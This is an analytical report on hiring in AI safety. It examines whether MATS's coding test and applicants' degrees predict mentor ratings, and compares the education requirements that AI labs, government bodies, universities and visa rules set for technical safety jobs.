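With so few fellows, each of these correlations has a margin of error of about 0.25. The average across the three cohorts is about −0.09, with a margin of about 0.15, so the true correlation among fellows could plausibly be from −0.24 to +0.06.

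The ratings are also a rough measure of research ability. Mentors scored fellows on domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to its aims. But the four scores mostly moved together, probably because a mentor who is impressed by a fellow tends to give high marks for everything. Some mentors are also stricter than others, so a 7 from one may mean the same as an 8 from another. The average rating stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 from cohort 6.0 to cohort 9.0, even though MATS changed how it selected fellows. The analyst takes this as a sign that better selection wouldn't improve quality much, but it could equally mean that mentors judge fellows against each other and give about the same average however strong the cohort is.

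The analyst recommends giving CodeSignal less weight or dropping it. That would save applicants time, and MATS has no evidence that the test identifies better researchers. However, the ratings cover only admitted applicants, and a test can be useful for choosing whom to admit even if it doesn't predict performance among those who get in.

### How selection hides a test's value

Range restriction is one reason. Suppose that a test correlates at 0.40 with performance among all applicants, and that a programme admits the top tenth on the test and ignores everything else. The fellows' scores will be much closer together than the applicants' were. If the applicants' scores have a standard deviation of 1, Sackett and colleagues calculate that the standard deviation among the top tenth is 0.41. Writing *r* for the original correlation and *u* for the remaining spread, the correlation among fellows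 is:

*ru* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*²)

With *r* = 0.40 and *u* = 0.41, this is 0.164 divided by 0.931, or about 0.18. The test is as good as before, but its correlation among the fellows is less than half as large. In a group of 70, a correlation of 0.18 would be hard to distinguish from zero.

Range restriction can't fully explain MATS's results, because it shrinks a positive correlation but never makes it negative. MATS also didn't admit people on their coding scores alone, so the fellows' scores should have varied more than in this example and the correlation should have shrunk less.

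A second effect can turn a correlation negative. Huber, Cohen and Staub, in *A 'compensatory selection' effect with standardized tests*, call it compensatory selection and illustrate it with basketball. Height helps in basketball, but among 540 players in the American professional league in 2018, taller players did not score more points. Their heights ranged from 5 feet 9 inches to 7 feet 3 inches, so this wasn't due to range restriction. A short player only gets into the league by being exceptionally good at everything else, while a very tall one may get in mostly because of his height.

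At MATS, an applicant with a poor coding score had to be impressive in some other way to get in, perhaps by having published good research, while an excellent coder could get in with less. If research experience helps fellows do well, it may offset the weaker coding of those who got in this way.

The table shows the size of this effect. It gives the correlation that would remain among fellows if a programme admitted the top tenth of applicants, assuming that the rest of the application is unrelated to the test and correlates at 0.40 with later ratings.

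| Test's correlation among all applicants | Test decides alone | Test and rest count equally | Rest counts twice as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (useless) | 0 | −0.22 | −0.15 |
| 0.20 (modest) | 0.08 | −0.07 | 0.04 |
| 0.40 (good) | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.25 |

Huber and colleagues argue that finding no correlation between test scores and later performance among admitted students is evidence that the test works. Their reason is that if selectors had combined a useless test with useful information, the correlation among the people they admitted would have been negative. They support this with simulations of applicants, not data on real ones, and it holds only if the selectors used the test and the rest of the application was a good guide to performance.

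MATS's average of −0.09 lies between the figures for a useless test and a modest one in both of the last two columns, and its margin of error includes both figures. On these assumptions, CodeSignal looks unlikely to have been a good test. But if the rest of the application correlated at 0.60 with ratings and counted as much as the test, even a test with a correlation of 0.40 would produce a figure of about −0.03. Nobody knows which assumption is right for MATS, so we can't tell from the ratings whether CodeSignal was useless, modestly helpful or good.

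The separate ratings contain one hint of compensatory selection. In cohorts 7.0 and 8.0, the coding score was most negatively related to commitment to AI safety (−0.29 and −0.33) and hardly related to research execution (−0.09 and −0.08). MATS would produce this pattern if it admitted some excellent programmers who cared less about safety, and some weaker programmers because they cared a lot. It could also be chance, particularly since mentors' four ratings mostly moved together.

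MATS could find out more by giving applicants the test and hiding the results until mentors had rated the fellows. When choosing fellows, mentors then couldn't let other strengths make up for a low coding score, or let a high score make up for a lack of other strengths. MATS would need about 190 fellows, or roughly two cohorts, to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.20.

### Do degrees predict ratings?

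MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* combines the coding score with the applicant's level of education and a count of the technical skills they had. For cohorts 8.0 and 9.0, it adds reviewers' scores for independence in research, publications, technical execution and motivation to work on AI safety. Together these explained 8% of the variation in ratings in cohort 7.0, 34% in 8.0 and 26% in 9.0. (The text says they explained less than 25% in every cohort, which is wrong for two of the three.)

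Some of this is luck, because with several measures and only 55 to 67 fellows, an analyst will always find some combination that seems to fit the ratings. Random numbers would have explained about 5 to 9% of the variation in cohort 7.0, so the real data did no better than chance there. They would have explained 11 to 14% in cohort 8.0 and 13 to 17% in cohort 9.0. The real data explained more than that in both cohorts, which suggests that the applications contained some useful information, more clearly in 8.0 than in 9.0.

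According to the analyst, the reviewers' scores for publications were the most consistent signal across cohorts. A publication is a sample of research, so this fits the general finding that samples of the work predict best.

The combined percentages don't show how much education contributed, but the analyst says that none of the measures, including education, was a strong predictor in all three cohorts. Education may still have been a moderate predictor, or a strong one in a single cohort.

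Compensatory selection also applies to degrees. A fellow admitted without a degree probably had something else to offer, such as an unusually good project, so fellows with and without degrees may get similar ratings even if degrees are a useful guide among applicants. Similarly, a lab manager may notice that colleagues without doctorates do as well as the others, but should be careful about assuming the same of applicants. The lab hired those colleagues because they were good enough without a doctorate, so they may be very different from most applicants who lack one.

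The Centre for Effective Altruism, a non-profit that supports the effective altruism movement, avoided this problem by looking at everyone who had applied for one of its engineering jobs. Of the 85 applicants, 48 passed the first sift, 35 later did a trial task, and eight passed it. The Centre made three offers. It recorded each applicant's highest degree as 1 for a bachelor's, 2 for a master's and 3 for a doctorate, and checked whether people with higher degrees got further.

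Degrees didn't predict how well applicants did, as far as the Centre could tell. Each step up in education multiplied the odds of passing the first sift by 1.10 and the odds of passing the trial task by 0.82, where 1 means no difference. Years of experience made no clear difference either. Applicants who had worked at one of the largest technology companies seemed to do somewhat better, but there were only seven of them.

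Only eight people passed the trial, so these estimates are extremely uncertain. Within the margin of error, each step up in education could have multiplied a candidate's odds of passing by anything from 0.19 to 2.85. A doctorate is two steps above a bachelor's, so it could have multiplied the odds by eight or cut them by more than 90%. Some candidates with little formal education still did well in the Centre's process, which is a reason not to reject engineers automatically for lacking a degree. But the Centre measured who passed a hiring process for software engineers, and passing doesn't guarantee that someone will do the job well, let alone do good research.

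None of this evidence compares the later research of people with and without doctorates. A large lab could do that by taking researchers who joined at about the same time and asking outside experts to judge their work several years later, without telling the experts the authors' names or degrees. The lab would learn whether doctorates mattered among the people it had hired. To learn whether doctorates were a useful guide for choosing among applicants, it would also have to follow some of the people it turned down.

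## Are AI labs asking for more qualifications?

In 2024 Anthropic told applicants to its alignment team that they didn't need any formal education credentials. By 2026 it was also asking them for a bachelor's degree or equivalent experience. The skills it wanted for the job stayed the same, though, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind have barely changed the education they ask for in similar jobs. Job advertisements are therefore weak evidence that the labs have raised their standards.

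### The same Anthropic jobs over two years

Two of Anthropic's research engineering jobs have been around long enough to compare each with an earlier version. One is on the Alignment Science team, which runs experiments on the risks from powerful AI systems. The other is in pre-training, the stage in which a language model learns from huge amounts of text. Pre-training engineers work on model architecture and on optimisers, the algorithms that adjust a model as it learns.

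In *Research Engineer, Alignment Science*, from April 2024, Anthropic told candidates they did not need "formal certifications or education credentials", and it set no minimum level of education. Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science*, from January 2026, repeats the statement about credentials but also requires, near the bottom, a bachelor's degree or equivalent experience. The latest version of the alignment listing is *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment* (2026). Anthropic's pre-training team had always wanted more, and listed a master's degree or PhD among the qualifications in both *Research Engineer, Pretraining*, which a job site took down in November 2024, and *Research Engineer, Pre-training*, from January 2026.

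| Date | Job | Education | Where it appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Alignment | No credentials needed | Anthropic's recruitment page |
| November 2024 | Pre-training | Master's or PhD | Copy on Built In |
| December 2025 | Alignment | No credentials needed; bachelor's "or equivalent experience" | Copy on Findroles |
| January 2026 | Alignment | Same as December 2025 | Anthropic's site |
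| January 2026 | Pre-training | Master's or PhD; bachelor's "or equivalent experience" | Anthropic's site |
| June 2026 | Alignment | No credentials needed; bachelor's or equivalent education, training or experience | Copy on Fast AI Jobs |

The two seemingly contradictory statements in the alignment advertisement can both be true, because nobody needs a degree if experience is as good as one. People with neither would have struggled in 2024 too, because Anthropic already wanted "significant" engineering experience. In a December 2024 copy of another research engineering advertisement, Anthropic asked for at least five years in industry but told candidates they didn't need credentials or any background in machine-learning research. For a recent dropout, the five-year requirement is a much bigger obstacle than the degree clause.

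The clause also became longer in 2026 without becoming stricter. A copy posted on 6 March has the short version and an advertisement posted on 12 April has the long one, so Anthropic probably changed it that spring. Under the short version, applicants need a degree "in a related field or equivalent experience". Under the long one, they can make up the equivalent from a combination of education, training and experience, and can show that they know the field through coursework or a job. Someone who left university after two years and then worked as a programmer could count both the study and the work, so the new wording is, if anything, better for dropouts.

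Anthropic's pre-training advertisement is harder to interpret, because someone with only a bachelor's degree meets the company's minimum but lacks the advanced degree listed as a qualification. The company encourages people to apply even if they don't meet every qualification, so the advanced degree may be a strong preference. In a January 2026 advertisement for other model-training work, Anthropic wrote "BA required, MS or PhD preferred". But its advertisement for a *Staff Machine Learning Engineer, Virtual Collaborator*, who would train Claude to do office work, has the bachelor's clause and doesn't mention an advanced degree. So alignment engineers needed less formal education than pre-training engineers, at least on paper, but about the same as some others who train models.

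### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and two non-profits

OpenAI has asked for more education than Anthropic in its main alignment job advertisement since at least March 2025. In the version of *Researcher, Alignment* on its site in November 2026, OpenAI looks for people with "a PhD or equivalent experience in research", the same wording as in a March 2025 copy.

The differences between OpenAI's teams are larger than the changes over time. OpenAI's June 2026 listing for *Researcher, Alignment Science* has no degree requirement. The team wants a strong record of solving technical problems, and its examples include programming competitions and mathematics contests. Like the olympiad results that Yudkowsky asked about in 2009, contest results are a credential that people usually earn while they are still in education. For *Researcher, Frontier Risk Mitigations*, listed in August 2026, OpenAI asks for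 "a Ph.D. or other degree", at least two years in AI safety and at least four in research engineering. Taken literally, a bachelor's degree in the right subject would meet the degree requirement, and experience could not replace it. But OpenAI lists this among the traits of people who "might thrive" in the job, so a recruiter may well make exceptions.

Google DeepMind asked for a bachelor's degree or equivalent experience in its advertisement *Senior Research Engineer, Alignment*, which was online by April 2024. It asks for much the same in *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment, DeepMind* (2026), posted in July, along with three years of experience. The earlier advertisement listed mathematics, physics and statistics as degree subjects, while the new one lists only computer science and related software fields, so a physicist may now have to rely on experience instead of a degree. However,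 these are different jobs, and the new advertisement follows a format that Google uses for other posts, so the safety team may not have chosen the subjects.

Seniority makes a bigger difference. In June 2026, for a senior staff scientist working on the safety of its Gemini models, DeepMind (2026) asked for a PhD or equivalent practical experience, six years of relevant work and at least one scientific publication. The same month, for a research scientist studying how people might lose control of AI, DeepMind (2026) asked for only a bachelor's degree or equivalent and two years of experience. But it also required experience in "a frontier AI research and development environment". Few organisations can provide that experience, so this requirement may exclude more people than requiring a PhD would.

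Google DeepMind's safety team is more relaxed in describing whom it wants. In a 2026 recruitment post on the Alignment Forum, it names no degree and says there is no one "type" it is looking for. Some of its jobs depend more on engineering skill than on research experience, and the team mostly cares how productive people are with AI coding agents. In a February 2025 post, it had already invited strong software engineers with some knowledge of machine learning to apply.

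METR and Redwood Research, two safety non-profits, also recruit technical staff without listing a degree requirement. These single advertisements are too few to establish a trend, but they show that some employers still leave the requirement out.

### How much experience equals a degree?

None of these employers says in its advertisement how much experience it treats as equivalent to a degree, and the answer can change when someone qualifies by years. Suppose Google counts four years of work as a bachelor's degree, and a woman starts programming professionally at 18. If those years also count towards the three years of experience the safety job requires, she qualifies at 22. If Google won't count the same years twice, she qualifies at 25, the same age as someone who graduated at 22 and then worked for three years.

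"Or equivalent" helps applicants without the degree much less when it follows "PhD" than when it follows "bachelor's degree". A programmer with a few years in industry can plausibly claim the equivalent of a bachelor's. To claim the equivalent of a doctorate, she would need several years of research experience, and a fellowship lasts only months. The easiest places to get that much experience are a PhD programme and a lab that has already hired her.

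Even when the written requirements treat a degree and equivalent experience equally, a recruiter in a hurry may favour candidates with degrees, because a degree is much easier to spot on a CV.

### Why did Anthropic add the clause?

Anthropic doesn't give a reason in the advertisements. If the work had become harder and now required more education, one would expect other requirements to have changed too, but those for the alignment job haven't. The advertisements from April 2024 and June 2026 list the same expected experience, optional strengths and sample projects, word for word. The lowest advertised salary rose from $280,000 to $350,000, which could mean that Anthropic now hires more experienced people, or just that it pays more. Interviewers could also have raised the standard without a change to the advertisement. But Anthropic still tells candidates that credentials are unnecessary,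 which it would have little reason to do if the team needed better-educated people.

Another possibility is that more people are applying for each job, and labs use the clause to reduce the number. Competition for fellowships has increased. Completed applications to MATS rose from 878 for cohort 7.0 to 2,210 for cohort 10.0, according to MATS. Cohort 7.0 was unusually small, though, and the increase from the previous cohort's 1,184 is 87%. The number of places has grown more slowly than applications, so the acceptance rate has fallen. Some of the latest increase may be because cohort 10.0 was the first to have applications reviewed centrally instead of separately by each group of mentors.

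MATS had a language model screen the extra applicants rather than asking for degrees. Google DeepMind's *Senior Research Scientist, Frontier AI, DeepMind* (2026) likewise contains a notice that Google uses AI tools to help assess candidates. The DeepMind safety team asks applicants for a paragraph on why they would be good at the job and another on why they want it, and a member of staff reads them. A degree requirement that accepts equivalent experience is a poor filter by comparison, because someone still has to read the CVs of people without degrees. If Anthropic had wanted fewer applications, it could have left out "or equivalent" and stopped telling people they didn't need credentials.

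Competition could still make the people who get hired better educated, even if no employer changes its rules. Suppose an employer ignores degrees and hires the applicants who score highest on its tests. Half of the applicants have doctorates, and they score half a standard deviation higher, on average, than the other half. If scores in each group follow a bell curve and the employer takes the top 15%, 69% of those it hires will have a doctorate. If it takes only the top 5%, the share rises slightly, to 74%.

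The clause is most likely standard wording for the whole company. Anthropic put the same sentence in advertisements for the alignment, pre-training and office-work jobs, always beside its policies on office attendance and visas. The sentence is also in the London version of the alignment advertisement, so it isn't used only for jobs in America. Standard wording would also explain why the pre-training advertisement contains two different education requirements.

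The newer version has separate entries for minimum education, field of study and years of experience. American employers must give the government much the same information when they sponsor a foreign worker for permanent residence, so immigration law may have influenced the wording. Consistent with this, Anthropic neither sponsors visas for its fellows nor applies the education clause to them, but both exceptions could also be because fellows aren't employees. The connection with visas is only a guess, though there is good evidence for a company-wide template.

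### Credential inflation

Credential inflation is a rise in the qualifications people need to get a job when the work hasn't become more demanding. If a bank hires school leavers as clerks in one decade and graduates for the same work in the next, the extra education helps the graduates beat other applicants but adds nothing to the work. In Spence's terms, the amount of education that separates more able workers from less able ones has gone up, and the more able have to pay for more of it.

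To show that this is happening in AI safety, researchers would need evidence that people hired for the same work have more education than their predecessors. Suppose a lab hired 20 alignment engineers in 2024, six with PhDs, and another 20 in 2026, 12 with PhDs. That would be suggestive, but with so few people it could be luck. Researchers would also need to check whether the engineers' work had changed and whether more people with PhDs had applied. If the share of applicants with PhDs had also doubled, the lab might be judging people exactly as before.

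The available figures don't show whether AI labs are asking for more qualifications. Anthropic has said that about half of its technical staff have PhDs, but that figure covers many kinds of work at a single point in time, so it can't show a trend. The share of MATS applicants at doctoral level rose up to cohort 9.0, but that reflects who wants to work in the field rather than whom the labs hire.

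A large collection of job advertisements would cover more employers but might give the wrong answer. Among these Anthropic advertisements, none from 2024 ask for a bachelor's degree and all of those for permanent jobs from 2026 do, which looks like a dramatic change. Job sites can make the change look even bigger. In a May 2026 copy of the London alignment advertisement, the job site Simplify moved the education clause from the end of the requirements to the top. Another site labelled Google's July 2026 advertisement for a senior research scientist "Degree Required: PhD", even though Google accepts equivalent practical experience. A researcher who relied on that label would wrongly count the job as closed to people without a PhD.

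## Which government and university jobs require a degree?

AI labs set their own hiring rules, and most accept experience in place of a bachelor's degree. Government bodies and universities have less freedom. Their rules may come from a personnel agency, a funder or immigration law, and interviewers usually can't change them.

Degree requirements vary in strictness. A legal bar excludes anyone without the degree, however good their work is. A stated minimum that allows an equivalent lets applicants show that they learned the same things elsewhere. Under an informal expectation, applicants without the degree can be hired, but they will usually lose to those who have it. Job advertisements don't always make clear which applies. In 2026 the European Union's AI Office described a technical job without mentioning a degree, although EU staff rules require one.

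### Britain's AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) does not require a degree for its technical jobs. Its *Misuse Red Team* advertisement, which closed on 30 September 2026, is for people who attack frontier models' safeguards to find weaknesses. It covers five levels of seniority, with salaries from £65,000 to £145,000, and sets no education requirement at any level.

The team would like applicants to have peer-reviewed publications at leading machine-learning conferences or journals. It expects research scientists in particular to show that they can choose good questions, typically through their publications. But it describes the experience it lists as examples, so an applicant doesn't need all of it. An engineer may be able to offer code instead of papers. In another advertisement for a research engineer, with a salary of £85,000, the Department for Science, Innovation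 & Technology, which runs the institute, listed "open-source software or published research outputs".

Civil service rules, which don't bind private companies, give applicants some protection against a hidden degree requirement. According to an April 2025 copy of a research engineering advertisement on the job site Jobijoba, the institute lists all of its selection criteria for the interviews because of these rules. The advertisement required nine kinds of skill and experience, from Python to teamwork, but not a degree. An interviewer who marked down an applicant for not having been to university would be using an unlisted criterion.

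Nationality and security checks are more likely than degree requirements to exclude people. UK AISI may be able to hire technical staff of any nationality, but its non-technical staff must meet the civil service's nationality requirements. Its misuse team strongly prefers people who are eligible for a counter-terrorist check. According to the institute, the check usually requires at least two years of recent residence in Britain, and the highest level of clearance usually requires ten.

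### US job series

The US federal government sorts its office jobs into occupational series, and the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) sets minimum qualifications for each. Whether a job at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) requires a degree depends on its series as well as the work. The table shows four series that an AI safety body might use.

| Series | Is a degree necessary? | What an applicant can offer instead |
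|---|---|---|
| Computer science (1550) | Yes | Nothing |
| Data science (1560) | No | 30 semester hours of relevant courses, plus further education or experience |
| Social science (0101) | No | Four years of relevant experience, or a mix of education and experience |
| Information technology (2210) | No | Relevant experience and skills |

CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). When NIST advertised for people to assess how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks, it listed the jobs in the computer science series. Applicants needed a bachelor's degree in computer science, or one in another subject that included 30 semester hours of mathematics, statistics and computer science. Half of those hours had to be in mathematics and statistics, including calculus. Applicants had to send transcripts as proof.

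A self-taught hacker with ten years of paid work finding security flaws would have been ineligible. The same basic requirements appear in an August 2026 copy of OPM's *Computer Science Series, 1550*, with no alternative based on experience, so the rule was not NIST's own. The job also required a current top-secret clearance, which probably excluded far more people than the degree requirement did.

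NIST applied almost the opposite rule when it advertised for a CAISI research scientist from 3 February to 3 March 2026. It put the job in the information technology series, and the advertisement states that "Education cannot be used to qualify for this position," so a doctorate alone would not have been enough. But NIST also wanted applicants to have written high-quality, peer-reviewed research and to have carried out research from start to finish. A dropout with good papers could meet these conditions, although most people with such a record will have got it by doing a PhD.

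For a job managing CAISI's partnerships with AI labs, NIST accepted a degree in a behavioural or social science, four years of relevant experience, or a combination of the two. The advertisement also includes the sentence about education not counting, which probably means that a degree can meet the basic requirement but can't replace the year of senior experience that applicants also need.

The data science series falls between these. OPM's *Qualifications Standard for Data Science Series, 1560* accepts people who never graduated if they have taken enough courses to make up a major. That means thirty semester hours, or about a year of full-time study at an American university. A student who left after three years of mathematics could therefore qualify with some experience, but a programmer who had never taken a course could not.

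OPM changed its standards for the information technology series in April 2026. An official told Nextgov/FCW that the new standards no longer include degree requirements (*OPM cuts degree requirements for government tech jobs in new standards*, 2026). The change mattered less for AI safety than it sounds, because CAISI had advertised its research scientist job without a degree requirement two months earlier.

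The larger change is in how applicants show they are qualified. OPM's *Competency-Based Qualification Standard Information Technology Management Series, 2210* requires them to reach a set level in each skill the job needs, so someone with ten years in a similar job can now fail to qualify. Agencies can check these skills with work samples, structured interviews and other tests. They may also accept an applicant based on outstanding achievements or publications that at least two qualified professionals have reviewed.

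OPM plans to rewrite all 604 series in this way, starting with information technology, according to MeriTalk. OPM's director, Scott Kupor, has criticised employers for treating a degree as a proxy for ability. If OPM applies the same principle to computer science, the degree rule for CAISI's cyber experts could disappear. OPM's guidance on the new standard still lists computer science as an example of a series that requires college courses.

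### The US Tech Force

The US Tech Force brings engineers into federal agencies for two years at a time. When it launched in December 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that candidates needed neither a traditional degree nor a minimum amount of experience, as long as they could demonstrate strong technical skills. They still had to meet the minimum requirements for each position, according to The Independent.

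The US Tech Force advertised until 17 July 2026 for engineers at GS-14, near the top of the ordinary federal pay scale. It set no education requirement, but applicants had to be US citizens or nationals and show skills normally gained through a year of work at the grade below. A 20-year-old who had just left university could apply, but would have had little chance.

The Tech Force's hiring process helps people with an unusual background because its advertisement lists the résumé review after the tests, whereas labs usually read CVs first. Applicants complete a questionnaire, then take general online tests and a 90-minute coding test, each with a pass mark. The Tech Force ranks qualified veterans ahead of everyone else. It recruits for government technology in general, so it is evidence of how the federal government can hire engineers, but not necessarily a route into AI safety.

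### The EU AI Office

The AI Office enforces the EU's AI Act, including its rules for the most capable models. In *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026), the European Commission invited people to express interest by 8 September 2026 in about 40 enforcement jobs that it expected to fill during 2027, if the budget allowed. Contracts start at one year and can last up to six.

One of the four profiles, for technology specialists, covers much of what AI safety researchers do, including model evaluations, interpretability, alignment and red-teaming. It does not mention a degree, but the Commission specifies education in two of the others. Legal officers need a master's degree in law and two years' experience, or a bachelor's and three years, and paralegals need a post-secondary diploma in a relevant subject. A reader could easily conclude that technology specialists need only the skills.

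Technology specialists also need a degree, because they belong to function group IV, one of the EU's categories of contract staff. *Cast Permanent*, a page from the EU's personnel selection office (EPSO), gives the minimum for this group as three years of completed university education. This excludes people who leave university after two years and self-taught researchers, even those who have written several papers.

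Under the EU's conditions of employment, an institution may accept professional training of an equivalent level instead of a degree for function group IV when this is in the interest of the service. The wording covers training rather than work experience, and the Commission did not mention this exception in its call, so an applicant would be unwise to rely on it.

The rule for function group III is much more lenient. According to EPSO, someone who finished secondary school and has three years of relevant experience can qualify. But the only AI Office profile in that group is for paralegals, so the rule does not help engineers.

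The Commission also requires EU citizenship, thorough knowledge of one EU language and satisfactory knowledge of another. A French graduate with little experience of AI safety can therefore be eligible for a job that is closed to an American professor, and to a French engineer who has done the same work for five years without a degree. Of the three bodies, the AI Office has the strictest education rule for technical staff. CAISI's rules vary by job, and UK AISI has no education rule for these staff.

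### University posts

A university may employ people with and without doctorates to work on the same AI safety project. The job title makes the difference.

Lecturers and professors almost always need a PhD. In Britain and the United States, this is generally university policy and not law, so universities can make exceptions. The physicist Freeman Dyson became a professor at Cornell in 1951 without a doctorate, and the philosopher Saul Kripke taught at Princeton with only a bachelor's degree. Both had already done famous work in their subjects. In Germany, state laws generally require professors to have a special aptitude for academic work and expect them to show it through a doctorate.

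Professorships usually require a doctorate partly because professors supervise doctoral students. Universities normally want the main supervisor to have a doctorate or an equivalent research record, since the supervisor judges when a thesis is ready to submit and prepares the student to defend it. An excellent engineer could teach a student to run better experiments, but she can't do a large part of a professor's job if the university won't approve her as a supervisor.

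Professors also have to win grants, and some funders have their own degree requirements. The European Research Council (ERC), which funds research across Europe, requires a PhD for its Starting and Consolidator Grants and bases eligibility on how many years ago the applicant earned it.

The ERC's Advanced Grants have no rule about academic training, but applicants need a record of significant achievements over about ten years. A self-taught researcher could in principle compete for one in mid-career, long after most academics have used earlier grants to build a group. Where the ERC does require a PhD, the rule applies only to the person who leads the project, so that researcher could still work on somebody else's grant, even one based on the researcher's own idea.

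Committees of academics then decide whom to appoint or promote by comparing candidates' publications and teaching and asking professors elsewhere for their opinion. A candidate who left university for a company's lab may have spent three years on secret research, which a committee can't give much credit for because it can't read it. A fellowship paper at a major conference would count, but a committee would usually compare it with several papers from a candidate with a PhD.

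Postdoctoral jobs are meant for people with PhDs, though universities often accept people who are about to finish one. In Britain, a university may appoint such a person as a research assistant and promote them to research associate, with higher pay, once they have the degree, even if their work stays the same. Someone who never started a PhD can sometimes get a research assistant job but would not be promoted in this way.

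Research engineers have a better chance without a degree. The Alan Turing Institute, a British research institute founded by universities and a government funder, sets a minimum qualification for a researcher who looks for security weaknesses, but accepts certifications or practical experience "in place of academic qualifications". This suits a subject in which self-taught people are common.

Other jobs require a degree. NIST gets some of its researchers through academic institutions instead of employing them directly. SURA, an association of American universities, advertised one such job, *NIST PREP AI Computer Scientist*, at a salary of $80,000 to $150,000. It requires a bachelor of science degree. An applicant without one might qualify for an information technology job at NIST but not for this one at the same site.

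Visiting fellowships are often the most flexible about degrees, because the head of a research centre may be free to invite anyone whose work is interesting. Visitors get colleagues, seminars and a university's name on their papers. But the university may not pay them, and they usually can't supervise doctoral students or lead a large grant. A visiting fellowship also doesn't lead to a professorship in the way a postdoctoral post can.

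### When the visa requires a degree

Visa rules may prevent an employer in the United States from hiring a foreigner without a degree, even if the employer doesn't care about degrees. The H-1B, the main American work visa for professional jobs, covers only jobs that normally require at least a bachelor's degree in a relevant subject, or its equivalent. The worker must have such a degree or enough training and experience to match it.

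The visa condition on the job creates a problem for employers that hire on skill. If a lab announces that people can do a job without a degree, an immigration official may question whether the job requires one. The phrase "or equivalent experience" is safer because the visa rules also recognise equivalents.

When assessing a worker, immigration officials can count three years of specialised training or work as one year of college. A bachelor's degree normally takes four years in America, so someone with no college needs 12 years of such training or work, and someone who has completed two years of college needs six.

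| College completed | Work needed |
|---|---|
| None | 12 years |
| 1 year | 9 years |
| 2 years | 6 years |
| 3 years | 3 years |

A year of work counts only if the applicant can show that it required specialised knowledge, that they did it alongside people with a degree or its equivalent in the subject, and that others recognise their expertise. Someone who learned to program alone might find it hard to prove the second point. Applicants can establish the equivalent of a degree in other ways, such as an evaluation by a university official with the authority to award credit for experience, but these also require evidence.

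Twelve years is much longer than other rules require. The American government itself accepts four years of experience in place of a social science degree for the CAISI partnerships job. IT professionals can qualify for the EU's Blue Card, a permit for skilled workers from other countries, with three years of recent relevant experience instead of a degree. A British Skilled Worker visa requires a graduate-level job, but the worker doesn't need a degree.

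The O-1A visa is an American alternative for people with "extraordinary ability" in science, education, business or athletics. It has no degree requirement. Unless they have won a major international award, applicants must satisfy at least three of eight criteria:

- a nationally or internationally recognised prize
- membership of an association that demands outstanding achievement
- articles about them in major media or professional publications
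- judging other people's work
- original contributions of major significance
- scholarly articles of their own
- an essential role at a distinguished organisation
- a high salary

Officials then consider all the evidence together and decide whether the person is among the small percentage at the very top of the field.

An ordinary graduate with a suitable job offer can meet the H-1B's education rule. Someone who dropped out can qualify for an O-1A if they have remarkable achievements, but a good, unremarkable engineer without a degree may qualify for neither visa until she is over 30. The H-1B also has an annual limit, and most private employers have to enter a lottery for a place. Universities are exempt from the limit, so a foreign graduate may find it easier to get a job at one.

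### One engineer, four employers

A hypothetical French programmer, aged 25, finished secondary school but never went to university. She has worked in software since she was 19, apart from a recent six-month research fellowship. During the fellowship she developed a way to test whether AI models behave differently when they detect that they are being watched, and a leading conference accepted her paper. She applies for technical jobs at a lab in Paris, a lab in San Francisco, the EU AI Office and a university.

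The lab in Paris is her best chance. She needs no visa, and if the lab asks for a bachelor's degree or equivalent experience, her more than five years of programming could plausibly count. A recruiter may still prefer graduates, so she should put the paper at the top of her CV.

The lab in San Francisco may want her just as much, but she doesn't have enough qualifying experience for an H-1B. Including the fellowship, she has six of the twelve years she needs, and she would be 31 before she had the rest. If she had completed two years of university before starting work at the same age, her six years might already be enough.

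An O-1A is possible but uncertain. Her paper would count as scholarly work, and the lab's offer might count as a high salary. She would need to meet at least one more criterion, perhaps by reviewing papers for a conference. She would also have to persuade officials that she is near the top of her field, and six months of research is not much evidence of that. If the lab has an office in London, it could offer her a job there instead, since a Skilled Worker visa would not require a degree.

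The AI Office is the only one of the four whose rules exclude her from the job she wants. She is an EU citizen and her project is close to the work of its safety specialists, but she hasn't completed the required three years of university. Her schooling and experience would meet the general minimum for function group III, but the only opening there is for a paralegal. She could apply for similar work at UK AISI, which doesn't require a degree and considers foreign applicants for technical jobs.

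At the university, she could be a research engineer if the department accepts experience in place of a degree, or a visiting fellow if a professor invites her. She can't be a postdoc, and she has almost no chance of a faculty job. She couldn't quickly solve this by starting a PhD, because European universities usually expect doctoral students to have a master's degree, or at least a bachelor's.

If she took a three-year bachelor's degree in France now, she would meet the AI Office's education rule at 28. American officials might not accept it as equal to a four-year American degree, but three of her years in software could count as the missing year. She would then meet the H-1B's education requirement three years earlier than if she kept working. She would still need a PhD to apply for an ERC Starting Grant.

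## What are the costs of ignoring degrees, and of requiring them?

The EU AI Office's degree rule would exclude the French programmer even if her paper were the best work on its subject. Any degree requirement can exclude capable people, but how many depends on the degree. Requiring some college education would have excluded two of the 63 people MATS admitted for winter 2023–24, while requiring a finished PhD would have excluded nine in ten.

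Requiring a degree may do an employer little harm. When 2,200 people apply for 120 places, someone nearly as good usually replaces the person the rule excludes, so that person bears most of the loss. The field loses more if the person is exceptional, as Chris Olah was. It also loses the years that able people spend earning a degree only to satisfy the rule.

Degree requirements may also reward prestige, though prestige can help predict research output. Angrist, Diederichs and Ellison (2026), in *Will The University Endowment Tax Slow Scientific Progress?*, found that economists with PhDs from the top eight American schools produce 60 to 75% more impact-weighted publications than comparable graduates of other American schools. Connections with journal editors don't appear to explain the gap. Differences among the elite schools were modest, so an employer would gain little by preferring one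 of them to another.

An employer that ignores degrees may rely more on acquaintances, forum reputation and references. This is tempting for an organisation with few senior researchers, because it can't supervise many beginners and a trusted colleague may already have worked with one of the candidates. But an outsider may find it harder to get to know the right researchers than to get a degree, for which universities at least publish entry requirements.

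### References at MATS

Applicants for MATS's summer 2026 cohort could name up to two referees, whom an AI model sorted by where they worked. According to MATS's *B4 — Do references (and their type) predict ranking?*, mentors ranked 19.6% of the 250 applicants who had a referee at an AI safety organisation, compared with 7.2% of all other applicants. The gap was smaller for every other type of referee.

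The comparison exaggerates the gap because "everyone else" includes 412 people with no referee on record, many of whom probably never got far enough to name one. Excluding them raises the 7.2% to 8.9%, but the rate for applicants with a referee in the field is still more than twice that.

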